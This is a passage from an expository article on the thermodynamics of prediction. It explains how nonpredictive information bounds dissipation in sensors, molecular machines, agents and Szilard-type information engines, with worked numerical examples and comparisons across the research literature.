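W − ΔF = kT (H[sₜ|xₜ₊₁] − H[sₜ|xₜ]).

The device has not moved, so its overall entropy H[sₜ] is the same before and after. Adding and subtracting it gives

W − ΔF = kT ({H[sₜ] − H[sₜ|xₜ]} − {H[sₜ] − H[sₜ|xₜ₊₁]}) = kT (I[sₜ; xₜ] − I[sₜ; xₜ₊₁]).

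The average work dissipated when the signal changes is therefore exactly kT times the nonpredictive information. Because the energies cancel, this holds for any shape of the dips, any number of states and any distance from equilibrium. The proof uses hardly any physics beyond the definitions of work and free energy, so the result depends mostly on the choice to calculate free energy given only the signal's present value.

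If the signal's next value depends on its past only through its present value, the nonpredictive information can't be negative. The device's state then carries information about xₜ₊₁ only through xₜ, so it can't carry more information about xₜ₊₁ than about xₜ. The nonpredictive information can be negative when the next value also depends on earlier values. *Prediction and Dissipation in Biochemical Sensing* (2013) describes a sensor whose response rate matches the frequency of its input, and whose state carries more information about the input three eighths of a period ahead than about its present value. If the time steps were that long, the nonpredictive information would be negative.

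The algebra holds even if the device influences the signal, but the interpretation requires that it doesn't, because a device that influences the signal can bring about the values its state "predicts". *Energy and information flows in autonomous systems* (2022), a review of how coupled systems exchange energy and information, describes an information flow of that sign as characteristic of a Maxwell's demon.

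### From one step to a whole run

Over many ticks, all the work enters in the work steps, but the free energy changes in both kinds of step. Total dissipation is therefore

W_diss = kT Σ (I[sₜ; xₜ] − I[sₜ; xₜ₊₁]) − Σ ΔF_relax,

where ΔF_relax is the change in free energy during a relaxation step. That change is never positive. With the signal fixed, it equals kT times the change in relative entropy between the device's actual probabilities and the equilibrium ones. The bath shuffles both sets of probabilities by the same random rule. This leaves the equilibrium set as it was and can only make the actual set harder to tell apart from it, so the relative entropy falls or stays the same.

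Dropping the relaxation term gives the lower bound:

W_diss ≥ kT × total nonpredictive information.

Marzen and Crutchfield (2017) rederived this bound in *Prediction and Power in Molecular Sensors* and noted that it depends on the assumption that free energy falls as the sensor settles. A sensor with its own fuel supply could violate that assumption, because fuel can hold it away from equilibrium while the signal is constant.

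Many authors define dissipation as the work minus the change in equilibrium free energy. Still and colleagues call this quantity excess work. Their dissipation is slightly smaller because it leaves out any free energy the device holds because it has not finished settling when the run ends, which could in principle be recovered. The lower bound applies to both quantities.

The same accounting extends Landauer's bound. From the first law and the definition of free energy, the heat a device releases is

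−Q = kT × (fall in H[s|x]) + W_diss.

Putting in the lower bound on dissipation gives

heat released ≥ kT × (fall in H[s|x] + total nonpredictive information).

Landauer's bound is the first term alone. The added term is zero whenever an operator drives the device on a fixed schedule, as in the laboratory resets of single beads. A fixed schedule has no uncertainty, so the device's state shares no information with it. A fast reset on a fixed schedule still wastes energy, but the relaxation term accounts for all of that waste. In the University of Hawaii's *Research Profile*, Still says the extended bound has direct consequences for the design of future nanoscale computers. Because the added term is zero on a fixed schedule, those consequences concern components whose driving varies unpredictably from run to run.

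Arne Grimsmo read the paper while working on quantum information in Auckland and soon found a quantum counterpart to its result (Piekema, 2015, *Life's quantum crystal ball*). In quantum systems too, nonpredictive information is associated with lost work.

### A bead that follows a switching signal

Suppose the signal is 0 or 1 and flips with probability 0.1 at each tick. The signal makes one dip 2.94 kT lower than the other, and a flip switches which dip is lower. The bead settles fully in every relaxation step, so it ends 95% of ticks in the lower dip. Quenneville and Sivak (2018) analysed a two-state device of this type in *Energy Dissipation and Information Flow in Coupled Markovian Systems*, including cases in which it settles too slowly to keep up with the signal.

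The nonpredictive information follows from two error rates. The bead disagrees with the present signal 5% of the time, so its memory is 0.4946 nats, as in the earlier copying example. It disagrees with the next signal if it is wrong now and the signal stays, or if it is right now and the signal flips. That happens with probability

0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.14.

An error rate of 14% leaves 0.4050 nats of uncertainty, so the predictive power is 0.2882 nats. The nonpredictive information is 0.2064 nats, so by the theorem each work step dissipates 0.206 kT on average.

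Calculating the wasted work from the energies, without using mutual information, gives the same figure. When the signal flips, the bead is in the lower dip 95% of the time and rises by 2.94 kT, and it is in the upper dip 5% of the time and falls by the same amount. A flip therefore takes 0.9 × 2.94 = 2.65 kT of work on average. The signal flips at a tenth of the ticks, so the average work is 0.265 kT per tick. Before the signal moves, the bead's average energy is 0.147 kT and its free energy is 0.147 − 0.199 = −0.051 kT. Afterwards the bead is in the upper dip 14% of the time, and its free energy is 0.412 − 0.405 = 0.007 kT. The free energy has risen by 0.059 kT, so the other 0.206 kT of work is wasted.

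The remaining 0.059 kT dissipates as the bead settles. It equals kT times the relative entropy between odds of 14 to 86 and the equilibrium odds of 5 to 95. Quenneville and Sivak measure how close the lower bound comes to the total dissipation by the share that occurs in work steps, which is 78% here.

The same bead gives very different results with other signals.

| Chance of a flip per tick | Memory (nats) | Predictive power (nats) | Lost when the signal moves | Lost in relaxation | Total work |
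|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.495 | 0.495 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.495 | 0.288 | 0.206 kT | 0.059 kT | 0.265 kT |
| 0.5 | 0.495 | 0 | 0.495 kT | 0.830 kT | 1.325 kT |

A signal that never flips does no work on the bead. The bead's whole memory is predictive, and keeping it takes no energy, just as storing an undisturbed bit takes none. A signal that flips half the time is a fresh coin toss at every tick. In *The cost of useless information* (Ball, 2012), Crooks uses the same case to explain that knowing the last toss came up heads tells you nothing about the next. All 0.495 nats of memory are then useless. The memory is the same size in every row because it depends only on the depth of the dips, so examining the bead alone would not reveal how much of its memory is useless.

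The bead releases 26.5 kT of heat over a hundred ticks of the signal that flips a tenth of the time. The bead's entropy given the signal is 0.199 nats at both the start and the end, so Landauer's bound for the whole run is zero. The extended bound is 20.6 kT.

### Where the energy goes

No heat flows during a work step, so the 0.265 kT of work is still in the bead just after the signal moves. Most of it still counts as lost, because someone who can see only the new signal can't recover it.

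Someone who also kept a record of the old signal would know, whenever the signal had just flipped, that the bead was almost certainly in the upper dip. By immediately swapping the dips again, this person could get back 2.65 kT per flip on average. That comes to 0.265 kT per tick, which is all of the work. Someone who sees only the new signal knows just that the bead is in the upper dip 14% of the time. This person does best by reducing the gap between the dips at once to 1.82 kT, the gap that would put the bead in the upper dip 14% of the time at equilibrium, and then widening it slowly to 2.94 kT. The net gain is 0.059 kT per tick. The difference between the two gains is 0.206 kT per tick, the energy equivalent of the bead's nostalgia.

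The same reasoning explains why raising a single dip by 2 kT dissipates nothing at the moment of the jump. The change is known in advance, so the bead's state shares no information with it, and the whole loss comes afterwards, as the bead settles. When the signal is random, part of that loss is counted in the work step instead. For the switching bead, this way of counting affects only how the 0.265 kT is divided between the steps, since all of it ends up in the water.

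Landauer's bound gives a more physical explanation of why the heat must appear. When the signal moves, the uncertainty about the bead given the signal rises from 0.199 to 0.405 nats, because the bead's position still partly reflects the signal's old value. As the bead settles, the uncertainty falls back to 0.199 nats, and this 0.206-nat drop in entropy releases at least 0.206 kT of heat. In a device that has reached a steady routine, the bound from nonpredictive information is therefore Landauer's bound applied to each relaxation step. This fits Ball's explanation that a machine with a finite memory must eventually erase whatever useless information it holds. A run can include an erasure at every tick and still start and end with the same entropy, because the signal makes the memory stale again after each erasure and so raises the entropy back.

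### Does efficiency require prediction?

The equality for each work step and the bound on the total are theorems. Still and colleagues drew from them the broader conclusion that any system built to have some memory must be predictive to dissipate as little energy as possible. They imagined evolution, or another adaptive process, fitting a device's dynamics to its surroundings, and suggested that their result may hint at a principle behind adaptation and self-organisation in biology.

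The condition about having some memory is essential, because the easiest way to stop the bead wasting energy is to make the dips level. The bead then wanders at random and the signal does no work on it, but its nostalgia is zero only because its memory is zero. *Thermodynamic cost and benefit of data representations* (Still, 2017) makes a similar point about information engines, devices that measure something, store the result and use it to extract work from heat. An engine that keeps no information is among those that dissipate least if the temperature is fixed and there is no other requirement.

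Deeper dips make the bead a better predictor, but they also make it more wasteful. For the signal that flips a tenth of the time, the figures are:

| Time in the lower dip | Gap between dips | Predictive power (nats) | Nonpredictive information (nats) | Total work per tick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 75% | 1.10 kT | 0.082 | 0.049 | 0.055 kT |
| 95% | 2.94 kT | 0.288 | 0.206 | 0.265 kT |
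| 99% | 4.60 kT | 0.351 | 0.286 | 0.450 kT |

Raising the device's accuracy from 95% to 99% adds 0.063 nats of predictive power and 0.080 nats of nostalgia. Better engineering can't eliminate the nostalgia, because the signal itself is partly random. For a binary signal that flips with probability 0.1, a standard inequality limits predictive power to (1 − 2 × 0.1)², or 64%, of memory. At least 36% of what any device stores about the signal's present value is therefore useless for predicting the next value.

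Efficiency favours prediction when the amount of memory is fixed and there is a choice about what to remember. Suppose a bead can be coupled to either of two signals, one that flips a tenth of the time and one set by a fresh coin toss at every tick. The bead holds 0.495 nats of memory in both cases, but following the steadier signal takes 0.265 kT of work per tick, while following the coin tosses takes 1.325 kT. The paper says only that minimising dissipation at fixed memory is "related to" finding the most predictive model at fixed memory. The two problems coincide if no free energy dissipates in relaxation, but otherwise the relaxation losses also count.

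### Proteins as predictors

The paper was written with molecular machines in mind, and Sivak explained the idea in comments that Ball published with his article. A protein's shape depends on conditions around it, such as acidity or the concentration of some ion, and takes time to adjust when they change. Until it does, the shape is correlated with past conditions, and that correlation is the protein's memory. A mutation that changes how tightly an enzyme binds a metal ion, or how quickly it releases the ion, therefore changes how the enzyme's state correlates with past ion concentrations. The paper's "implicit model" is the set of correlations between the device's state and the signal, so the protein doesn't need to represent a forecast.

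Sivak's main example was ATP synthase, a rotary machine that uses a flow of protons across a membrane to make ATP. He argued that, to run efficiently, it should retain traces of molecular events that help predict when the next proton will arrive and lose all trace of ordinary collisions with water molecules. The predictive events correspond to the steady signal, and the collisions to the coin tosses. But he added that he and his coauthors were hesitant to commit to any one example, partly because specialists might dispute the details and partly because some subtle rearrangement of the water might turn out to be predictive.

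ATP synthase also fits the theorem's conditions poorly. Quenneville and Sivak treat one half of the machine, F₀, as the signal and the other half, F₁, as the device that responds to it. But *Energy and information flows in autonomous systems* describes the same machine as an engine whose halves act on each other. If F₁ pushes back on F₀, the device influences its own signal, and its nostalgia can't be interpreted as simply as that of a bead that only follows its signal. A sensor that measures the concentration of a chemical outside the cell without changing it fits the conditions better.

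Extending the argument from molecules to evolution requires the further premise that using energy efficiently gives living things a competitive advantage. In the University of Hawaii profile, Still says that if this is so, predictive inference emerges as the strategy of choice. Her lecture slides, *Thermodynamic limits of information processing (in living systems)*, label two proposals "provocative statements": that living systems might predict in order to be efficient, and that prediction might be a signature of life. The 2022 review also mentions selection for economical predictors only as a possibility.

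Piekema reports that Still and Crooks won a grant of almost $130,000 in 2015 to find out whether predictive systems use energy more efficiently. Still also argued that an organism might not minimise waste, because someone who identifies a tiger accurately but slowly, or saves energy by running away at a gentle pace, gets eaten. She therefore wanted to know whether prediction makes a system more efficient at a given speed. The 2012 theorem does not settle that, because it relates waste to memory for whatever dynamics a device has and does not compare the best devices that must respond in a fixed time.

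## What does the prediction result leave out?

The 2012 theorem relates wasted work to memory, but it gives no reason for a system to have a memory. A bead with level dips has no nonpredictive information because it doesn't respond to the signal, and when the signal flips at a tenth of the ticks, only a bead that doesn't respond can have none. Still and colleagues reach their conclusion about prediction by adding a plausible premise from biology that the theorem doesn't supply: many biological functions require some correspondence between a molecule and its environment, so the molecule's memory can't be zero.

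### Only one tick ahead

The theorem compares the device's state only with the signal's present and next values. This is enough for signals whose next value depends on the past only through the present value, because the state can then carry information about later values only through what it carries about the next one. For these signals, nothing the theorem counts as waste could have been useful later.

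In some signals, the present value predicts later values but not the next one. Suppose two independent signals appear alternately, one at odd ticks and the other at even ticks, and each flips with probability 0.1 between its own appearances. A bead that settles fully at every tick holds 0.495 nats about the present value. The next tick shows the other signal, so the bead's predictive power is zero and its whole memory counts as nostalgia, as it would if the bead had followed coin tosses. Yet the same state carries 0.288 nats about the value two ticks ahead. The 0.495 kT is still lost when the signal moves, because the bead settles to a new value before the old one becomes useful.

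A device with a longer memory could do better. Suppose a second bead takes over the first bead's old position at every tick. The pair still holds 0.495 nats about the present value, but the second bead carries 0.288 nats about the next one, so the nonpredictive information falls to 0.206 nats. Information that will be useful later therefore counts as waste when the device acquires it. It reduces the total only if the device keeps it until the tick before it is needed. Beads that merely settle in their dips can't pass readings along, so the device would need an extra mechanism, which may also use energy. Still and colleagues mention that one could define memory over a stretch of past values and prediction over a stretch of future ones, but their theorem uses only the instantaneous quantities.

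### How much of the loss is nostalgia?

Nonpredictive information sets a lower bound on the total dissipation, and the actual total can be much larger. Quenneville and Sivak calculated the gap for two-state devices like the bead, driven by a signal with two states. Let κ be the rate at which the signal switches and k the rate at which the device responds. (Here k is the harmonic mean of the device's two hopping rates, so the slower hop largely determines it.) Once the device has reached a steady routine, if the energy gap is small compared with kT and the time steps are short,

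nostalgia / total dissipation = k/(k + κ).

In the calculations, nostalgia accounted for a larger share of the loss when gaps were larger, so its share at small gaps is the minimum. That minimum is 91% if the device responds ten times faster than the signal switches, 50% if the speeds are equal, and 9% if the device is ten times slower.

Nostalgia's share approaches 100% as the signal gets slower. For the bead, it rises from 78% to 97% when the chance of a flip per tick falls from a tenth to a hundredth. When a flip is unlikely, the bead's probabilities given the new signal are only slightly out of equilibrium. The relaxation loss shrinks roughly as the square of that difference, while the nostalgia shrinks only in proportion to the chance of a flip.

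The formula is exact for small gaps, but the claim that it gives a minimum rests on numerical calculations over many combinations of gaps and rates. The calculations included devices whose speed depends on the signal, and signals that spend longer in one state than the other. Quenneville and Sivak suggest the minimum should also hold for systems with more states, but don't prove it.

### Waste or learning?

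When the switching signal moves, the information it shares with the bead falls from 0.495 to 0.288 nats. This loss is the nostalgia. As the bead settles, it gains information about the signal's new value, and the shared information rises back to 0.495 nats. Andre Barato, David Hartich and Udo Seifert called this gain "learning" in 2014. In a steady state the loss and the gain must be equal, since otherwise the shared information would drift up or down.

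The same holds in continuous time, where quantities per tick become rates. As *Energy and information flows in autonomous systems* explains, one can split the rate of change of mutual information into a part due to the signal's moves and a part due to the device's moves. The device's part is the learning rate. If the device does not influence the signal, the signal's part is negative or zero, and its size is the rate of nostalgia. At steady state, therefore,

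learning rate = rate of nostalgia.

This equality fails while a device is adapting to a new situation, because the device can then gain information faster than the information goes out of date.

In the study of prediction, this number measures useless memory, but Barato and his colleagues used it to measure how well a sensor does its job. They divided it by the sensor's entropy production (its dissipation in units of kT) to get an efficiency between 0 and 1. At steady state this efficiency equals the fraction that Quenneville and Sivak calculated, so the bead is a 78% efficient sensor.

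Hartich, Barato and Seifert (2015), in *Sensory capacity*, added a second measure. They divided the learning rate, which is based only on the sensor's present state, by the transfer entropy rate, which is the rate at which the sensor's whole history gains information about the signal. This ratio, the sensory capacity, reaches its maximum of 1 when the sensor's present state contains as much information about the signal as its whole history does.

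Their example is a cell whose receptors bind a chemical, so that the number of occupied receptors follows the signal, which is the concentration outside. More receptors mean less noise. The table applies their formulas to receptors that respond ten times faster than the signal changes. It gives noise relative to the random fluctuations that drive the signal, and rates per relaxation time of the signal.

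| Sensor noise | Learning rate (nats) | Dissipation | Efficiency | Sensory capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 9.9 | 909 kT | 1% | 20% |
| 1.01 | 4.5 | 9.0 kT | 50% | 100% |
| 100 | 0.08 | 0.09 kT | 90% | 40% |

The most efficient sensor in the table has a learning rate of almost zero. The most precise sensor has the highest learning rate, roughly twice that of the middle one, but it dissipates about 100 times as much. Its capacity is also low, because it lags slightly behind the signal and its recent history contains information that could correct for the lag. A cell can store some of that history in internal proteins, which it modifies using ATP. This can bring the precise sensor's capacity close to 1, but a less noisy memory uses more ATP. Over the range of memories that Hartich and colleagues plotted for this sensor, efficiency never exceeded about 2.4%.

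They also proved that sensors in general face a trade-off between capacity and efficiency. A sensor with a capacity of 1, whose present state sums up its history perfectly, has an efficiency of at most one half. The proof assumes that one can always imagine adding a memory that holds the sensor's entire history. In terms of the 2012 theorem, such a sensor must dissipate at least twice its nostalgia, so it cannot come close to the lower bound on dissipation.

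The table also casts doubt on extending Quenneville and Sivak's minimum to continuously varying signals. With a two-state signal, a device ten times faster than the signal would have an efficiency of at least 91%, but the precise sensor's efficiency is 1%. A two-state signal stays constant between switches, so the device has time to settle, whereas a continuously varying signal keeps the sensor lagging behind it. Slowing the signal still raises the efficiency towards 100%, but the signal would have to be about ten thousand times slower than the precise sensor, rather than ten, for the efficiency to reach 91%.

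### Is a fast learner a good sensor?

Brittain, Jones and Ouldridge (2017), in *What we learn from the learning rate*, asked whether a high learning rate indicates a good sensor. In the simplest case, a single receptor following a concentration that switches between two levels, the settings that give a high learning rate also tend to give high mutual information, but more complicated systems behave differently.

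One counterexample is a pair of proteins bound together, each with two states. Matching states have 3.5 kT less free energy than mismatched ones. At equilibrium the proteins share 0.56 nats of information, but the learning rate is zero because every change happens as often as its reverse and neither protein systematically follows the other. The pair also dissipates no energy, so two things that act on each other can stay strongly correlated without energy loss, although neither is then a sensor of the other. When Brittain and colleagues modelled an outside energy source driving one protein increasingly hard, the mutual information fell steadily while the learning rate rose to a peak and then fell.

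In another example, the receptor does not affect the signal. The concentration rises and falls in a cycle of small random steps, and as the steps get finer, the cycle becomes almost perfectly regular. The mutual information rises to a plateau, but the learning rate falls to zero because the receptor's information hardly goes out of date. The receptor still lags behind the concentration and dissipates energy as it catches up. Nearly all of that loss comes from relaxation, so the lower bound from nostalgia, or useless memory, approaches zero although the loss does not.

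Maximising the learning rate can also make a sensor worse. Brittain and colleagues took a cyclic signal with 40 states that moves faster through some parts of its cycle than others, and varied only the receptor's speed. Faster receptors always had more information about the signal's present value and its value at the later times the researchers plotted, but the learning rate peaked at an intermediate speed. A receptor tuned for the highest learning rate would therefore lag unnecessarily, and one tuned for the lowest would never respond at all.

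The interpretation as waste works better when the amount of memory is fixed. If two sensors have equal information about the present signal, but one tracks features that are less predictive of the future, that sensor must refresh its information more often and so has the higher learning rate. Brittain and colleagues argue that it is, if anything, the worse sensor. This agrees with the 2012 paper's comparison of devices with equal memory, but in general neither maximising nor minimising the learning rate will find the best sensor.

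They also ask who supplies the energy. A passive receptor uses no fuel, and whatever changes the concentration outside does the work. Likewise, in the model of Hartich and colleagues, the signal supplies the energy that the receptors dissipate, and the cell supplies only the ATP for its protein memory. This weakens the evolutionary argument that Still and colleagues built on their theorem, because if an organism doesn't provide the wasted energy, natural selection doesn't directly favor reducing the waste. The argument is stronger for a molecular motor, which can use the energy it saves to carry a larger load.

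### When the device acts back

The theorem's interpretation assumes that the device doesn't influence the signal, but animals, cells and many molecular machines change the surroundings they respond to. The second law still applies to each part of such a system once one includes the information passing between them. Let L be the rate at which the device's moves raise the mutual information between device and environment. At steady state, the version in *Energy and information flows in autonomous systems* is

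heat released by the device ≥ kT × L,

heat released by the environment ≥ −kT × L.

If the device has no influence on its environment, L can't be negative, and the first line is the bound from nostalgia. If each influences the other, L can have either sign. When L is negative, the device may absorb heat from its surroundings and turn it into work, as Maxwell's demon would, while the environment releases at least as much heat. Adding the two lines shows that the whole system never absorbs heat on balance. An engine can therefore use the change in information that counts as waste in a sensor. In one model of ATP synthase that the review describes, the machine produces the most power only when both information and energy flow between its halves.

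Excess work, the usual measure of waste, also stops measuring dissipation when there is feedback. Large, Ehrich and Sivak (2021), in *Free-energy transduction within autonomous systems*, showed that the excess work one component does on another can be negative when the second acts back on the first. Adding the rate at which the first component's moves change the mutual information between the two gives a quantity that can't be negative at steady state. For a bead that only follows its signal, this correction subtracts the nostalgia and leaves the loss in relaxation.

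It can also be hard to decide where the device ends and its environment begins. For two interacting particles, one could follow each particle separately, or follow their average position and their separation. Matsumoto, Sasa and Dechant (2025), in *Learning rate matrix and information-thermodynamic trade-off relation*, showed that the learning rate depends on this choice. In any system with linear forces and a steady state, some rotated set of coordinates makes all the learning rates zero. This dependence matters little for a receptor and the chemical outside it, which have a physical boundary between them, but it matters more when someone draws the boundary for convenience.

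### Agents that should forget

Fiderer, Barth and colleagues (2025), in *Information Thermodynamics of Agents*, studied an agent that acts on its environment and tries to extract as much work as possible. In each round the agent receives a physical system that encodes a symbol, the percept. It replaces the percept with another symbol, the action, and the environment turns the action into the next percept. Both agent and environment can have memory. Turning a predictable symbol into a random one yields work, as letting Szilard's molecule expand does. If M is the agent's memory, A its action and S the percept that follows, the most work it can extract per round, averaged over a long run, is

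kT × (H[A|M] − H[S|M]).

The agent therefore gains from being uncertain about the symbol it hands over and certain about the symbol it gets back.

Fiderer and colleagues call an agent maximally predictive if its memory contains all the information in past percepts and actions that helps predict the next percept. Because this must hold in every round, the agent must also keep information that will become useful only later, which avoids the one-step problem in the 2012 theorem. They first considered environments that the agent's actions do not affect. For any size of memory, the agents that extract the most work are exactly those that choose their actions completely at random, keep no memory of them, and predict as well as that size of memory allows. Earlier work had found the same link between prediction and efficiency for agents with enough memory to predict perfectly.

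When an agent's actions affect what it perceives next, the most predictive agent need not gain the most energy. In the simplest counterexample, action 0 always produces percept 0, and action 1 produces percept 0 or 1 with equal probability. The best agent has no memory and chooses 0 about 71% of the time, gaining 0.188 kT per round. An agent that chooses completely at random gains 0.131 kT. A maximally predictive agent must remember its last action, because the next percept depends on it. It is then never uncertain about the symbol it outputs, so it gains no energy, and it loses energy whenever it chooses 1.

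Rewriting the formula shows where the energy goes. The work per round equals

kT × (H[A] − H[S]) − kT × (I[M;A] − I[M;S]).

The second term, like nostalgia, is a difference: the agent's information about its action minus its information about the resulting percept. If the environment has no memory, the percept can't contain more information about M than the action did, so the term never adds to the work. In the 2012 setting, a device could reduce its losses by remembering only what predicts the signal. Here, only the action predicts the percept, and remembering the action loses at least as much as the prediction gains.

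The second example gives the environment some memory. A 1 is always followed by a 0, and a number r between 0 and 1 sets how strongly the agent's actions influence the percept that follows a 0. At r = 0 they have no influence, and a predictive agent with two memory states extracts 0.231 kT per round, compared with 0.057 kT for an agent without memory. For r strictly between 0 and 1, the best two-state agents found numerically predict better than an agent without memory but worse than a maximally predictive one, and agents with three or four states did no better. At r = 1 the agent's actions fully determine the percepts, and an agent can again be predictive and extract the most work possible.

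The theorem about feedback shows only that environments of this kind exist, not how common they are. It also assumes ideal, slow operations and an agent designed with full knowledge of the statistics of its environment. The formula covers the agent's energy but not the energy the environment uses to produce the percepts. Fiderer and colleagues leave open whether, for environments with memory, the most work an agent can extract ever equals the least work the environment must supply.

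## When does a memory repay what it costs?

In the 2012 theorem, memory can only cause loss, and a device that stores nothing wastes no energy when its signal changes. An information engine, by contrast, turns part of its stored information back into work. Susanne Still analysed such engines in a 2017 preprint, published in *Physical Review Letters* in 2020. The central difficulty, as Still explains in the 2020 lecture *Thermodynamic efficiency implies predictive inference*, is that an engine often can't observe the quantity it needs.

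Let x be what the engine can observe, z the record it makes of x, and y what it needs to know to extract work. In Szilard's box, x and y are effectively the same, since the molecule's position shows which side it is on. In general, the engine has to infer y from z.

Before the engine makes the record, z and x are independent. Afterwards they share I[X;Z] nats of information, so the joint entropy of the memory and the box has fallen by that amount. By the second law, at least kT I[X;Z] of heat must go into the bath, and running the memory over a whole cycle takes at least that much work. Sagawa and Ueda found the same minimum for measuring and erasing together.

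The return depends on y. The engine's machinery acts only on y, and once it has finished, z no longer carries any information about y. The entropy has then risen by I[Y;Z], so the engine can have drawn at most kT I[Y;Z] of heat from the bath and delivered it as work. Whatever else z records about x goes unused. The engine therefore loses at least

kT × (I[X;Z] − I[Y;Z])

per cycle. Still calls I[Y;Z] the relevant information and the difference in brackets the irrelevant information. The difference can't be negative, because z carries information about y only through x. If x is the present value of a signal, y its next value and z the state of a device, the irrelevant information is exactly the nostalgia of the 2012 theorem.

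### A box in thirds

Still's example is a box with one molecule and a wall that moves up and down. Extracting work requires information about whether the molecule is above or below the wall, but the engine can measure only the molecule's horizontal position. Parts of the box are blocked off, so the horizontal position gives some information about the vertical one. The molecule can only be above the wall in the third of the box at one end and only below it in the third at the other end. In the middle third, it is equally likely to be on either side. The molecule is equally likely to be in each third.

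A record of which third holds the molecule contains ln 3, or 1.099 nats, so it requires at least 1.099 kT of energy. Two thirds of the time, the record shows which side of the wall the molecule is on, and the engine extracts kT ln 2 of work. The rest of the time, the molecule is in the middle third, and the engine's best option is to leave the wall where it is and extract nothing. The average work extracted is two thirds of kT ln 2, or 0.462 kT, so the engine loses at least 0.637 kT per cycle.

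Daimer and Still (2023), in *The physical observer in a Szilárd engine with uncertainty*, explain this loss by splitting the record into two parts: whether the molecule is in the middle third and, if not, which end it is in. The first part holds 0.637 nats and gives no information about whether the molecule is above or below the wall.

A coarser record shows only whether the molecule is in the left or right half of the box. It requires 0.693 kT, and the engine's guess about the wall is then right five times in six, which recovers 0.243 kT. The loss falls to 0.451 kT, but the energy recovered also falls by nearly half.

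### One temperature, then two

At a single temperature, the most net work an engine can deliver is minus kT times the irrelevant information in its memory, so its net work is never positive. Szilard's original engine reaches the maximum of zero net work with a perfect left-or-right record, which contains no irrelevant information. It also reaches zero with no record at all, so there is no energetic reason to prefer having the record.

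In the box of thirds, every record that holds any information loses energy, so the engine does best by not running. A record free of irrelevant information would have to treat the left and middle thirds alike, because the molecule can be on the same side of the wall in both, and the right and middle thirds alike for the same reason. It would then treat all three alike and record nothing.

Some models of information engines avoid this conclusion because they start with a memory already written and include only the work it releases. Still and Daimer (2021), in *Partially Observable Szilárd Engines*, count the work over the whole cycle, because an engine that needs a memory also has to run it.

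The engine can gain net work if it writes its memory at temperature T and extracts work at a higher temperature T′. Between the two steps, someone isolates the box from its surroundings and compresses it along an axis independent of x and y, which warms the gas without disturbing the memory. Compressing the gas to about 35% of its original volume doubles its temperature. After the extraction, the box expands along the same axis and cools again, returning exactly the work that the compression took. Writing a nat of memory still takes kT of work, but a nat of relevant information now returns up to kT′. The warmer bath can't be arbitrarily hot, because the memory has to survive until the engine has used it.

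With a perfect record, Szilard's engine then becomes an ordinary heat engine of the best possible kind, with the Carnot efficiency 1 − T/T′. All its net work comes from the temperature difference. Irrelevant information lowers the efficiency to

1 − (T/T′) × I[X;Z]/I[Y;Z].

If T′ is four times T, the Carnot efficiency is 75%, but the box of thirds with its three-way record reaches only 41%.

Each record has its own break-even point, the temperature ratio at which the energy it uses equals the energy it returns. The figures below follow from formulas in Daimer and Still's paper.

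| Record kept | Stored (nats) | Relevant (nats) | Pays when T′/T exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which third | 1.099 | 0.462 | 2.38 |
| Which half | 0.693 | 0.243 | 2.86 |
| Left third or elsewhere | 0.637 | 0.318 | 2.00 |
| Left or right third, with a coin toss for the middle | 0.462 | 0.243 | 1.90 |

In her lecture, Still calculates that the "which third" and "which half" records do equally well at a ratio of about 1.85, and that the more detailed record does better above that. But both lose 0.245 kT per cycle at that ratio, so an engine with only those two options should stay idle until the ratio reaches 2.38.

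The coin-toss record in the last row supports the same guesses about the wall as the "which half" record and returns the same work, but it requires 0.231 kT less energy. When the molecule is in the middle third, the "which half" record still stores whether it was left or right of centre, which is useless there, while the coin toss stores nothing about the molecule.

### The best record as a compression problem

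An engine need not choose from a short list. In general, a record is a set of probabilities p(z|x), one for each pairing of a reading x with a memory state z. Subtracting the cost from the return gives

net work ≤ kT′ × (I[Y;Z] − λ I[X;Z]), with λ = T/T′.

Finding the p(z|x) that maximizes the right-hand side is the information bottleneck problem. Naftali Tishby, Fernando Pereira and William Bialek posed it in 1999 as a way to compress data while keeping their information about a chosen target. The user chooses λ in their version, whereas the two temperatures determine it in Still's engine.

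At the best record, no small change in p(z|x) alters the net work. With the probabilities for each x adding up to one, that condition becomes

ln [p(z|x)/p(z)] = (1/λ) Σ p(y|x) ln [p(y|z)/p(y)] + a constant for each x,

where the sum runs over the values of y. Rearranging gives

p(z|x) ∝ p(z) exp(−D[p(y|x)‖p(y|z)]/λ).

D is the relative entropy between the forecast of y from the reading and the forecast from the memory state. A reading is therefore more likely to go into a memory state whose forecast resembles its own, and two readings with the same forecast have the same probability of going into each state. When the extraction bath is much hotter than the memory, λ is small and the exponential is steep, so each reading almost always goes into the state with the closest forecast. Because p(z) and p(y|z) on the right-hand side depend on p(z|x), a computer solves the equation by repeated substitution.

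The bounds on the energy a memory requires and the energy it returns follow from the second law, but the rule that an observer should remember whatever minimises the loss doesn't. For that, Still adds the assumption that observers gain nothing from records that make extra waste unavoidable. She specifies that this concerns the lowest loss a record permits, not the loss an engine actually incurs. An engine running fast may dissipate far more than the bound, and the record with the lowest bound may not be the one that loses the least at that speed.

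### An inexact copy that beats an exact one

In the smallest example with a real trade-off, x takes two values with equal probability, and y agrees with x 90% of the time. The temperatures satisfy T = 0.6T′. The engine keeps a copy of x, and its designer chooses how often the copy is wrong. All amounts in the table are per cycle, in units of kT′.

| Copy is wrong | Cost | Greatest return | Net work |
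|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.416 | 0.368 | −0.048 |
| 5% | 0.297 | 0.288 | −0.009 |
| 10% | 0.221 | 0.222 | 0.001 |
| 20% | 0.116 | 0.120 | 0.004 |
| 30% | 0.049 | 0.052 | 0.003 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The perfect copy uses more energy than it returns, while the copy with a 20% error rate returns slightly more than it uses. Cutting the error rate from 20% to zero would add 0.500 nats of memory but only 0.248 nats of relevant information. About half of the added memory would therefore be relevant, and at these temperatures at least 60% must be relevant to return the energy used to store it. The net energy gain is largest at an error rate of about 19%.

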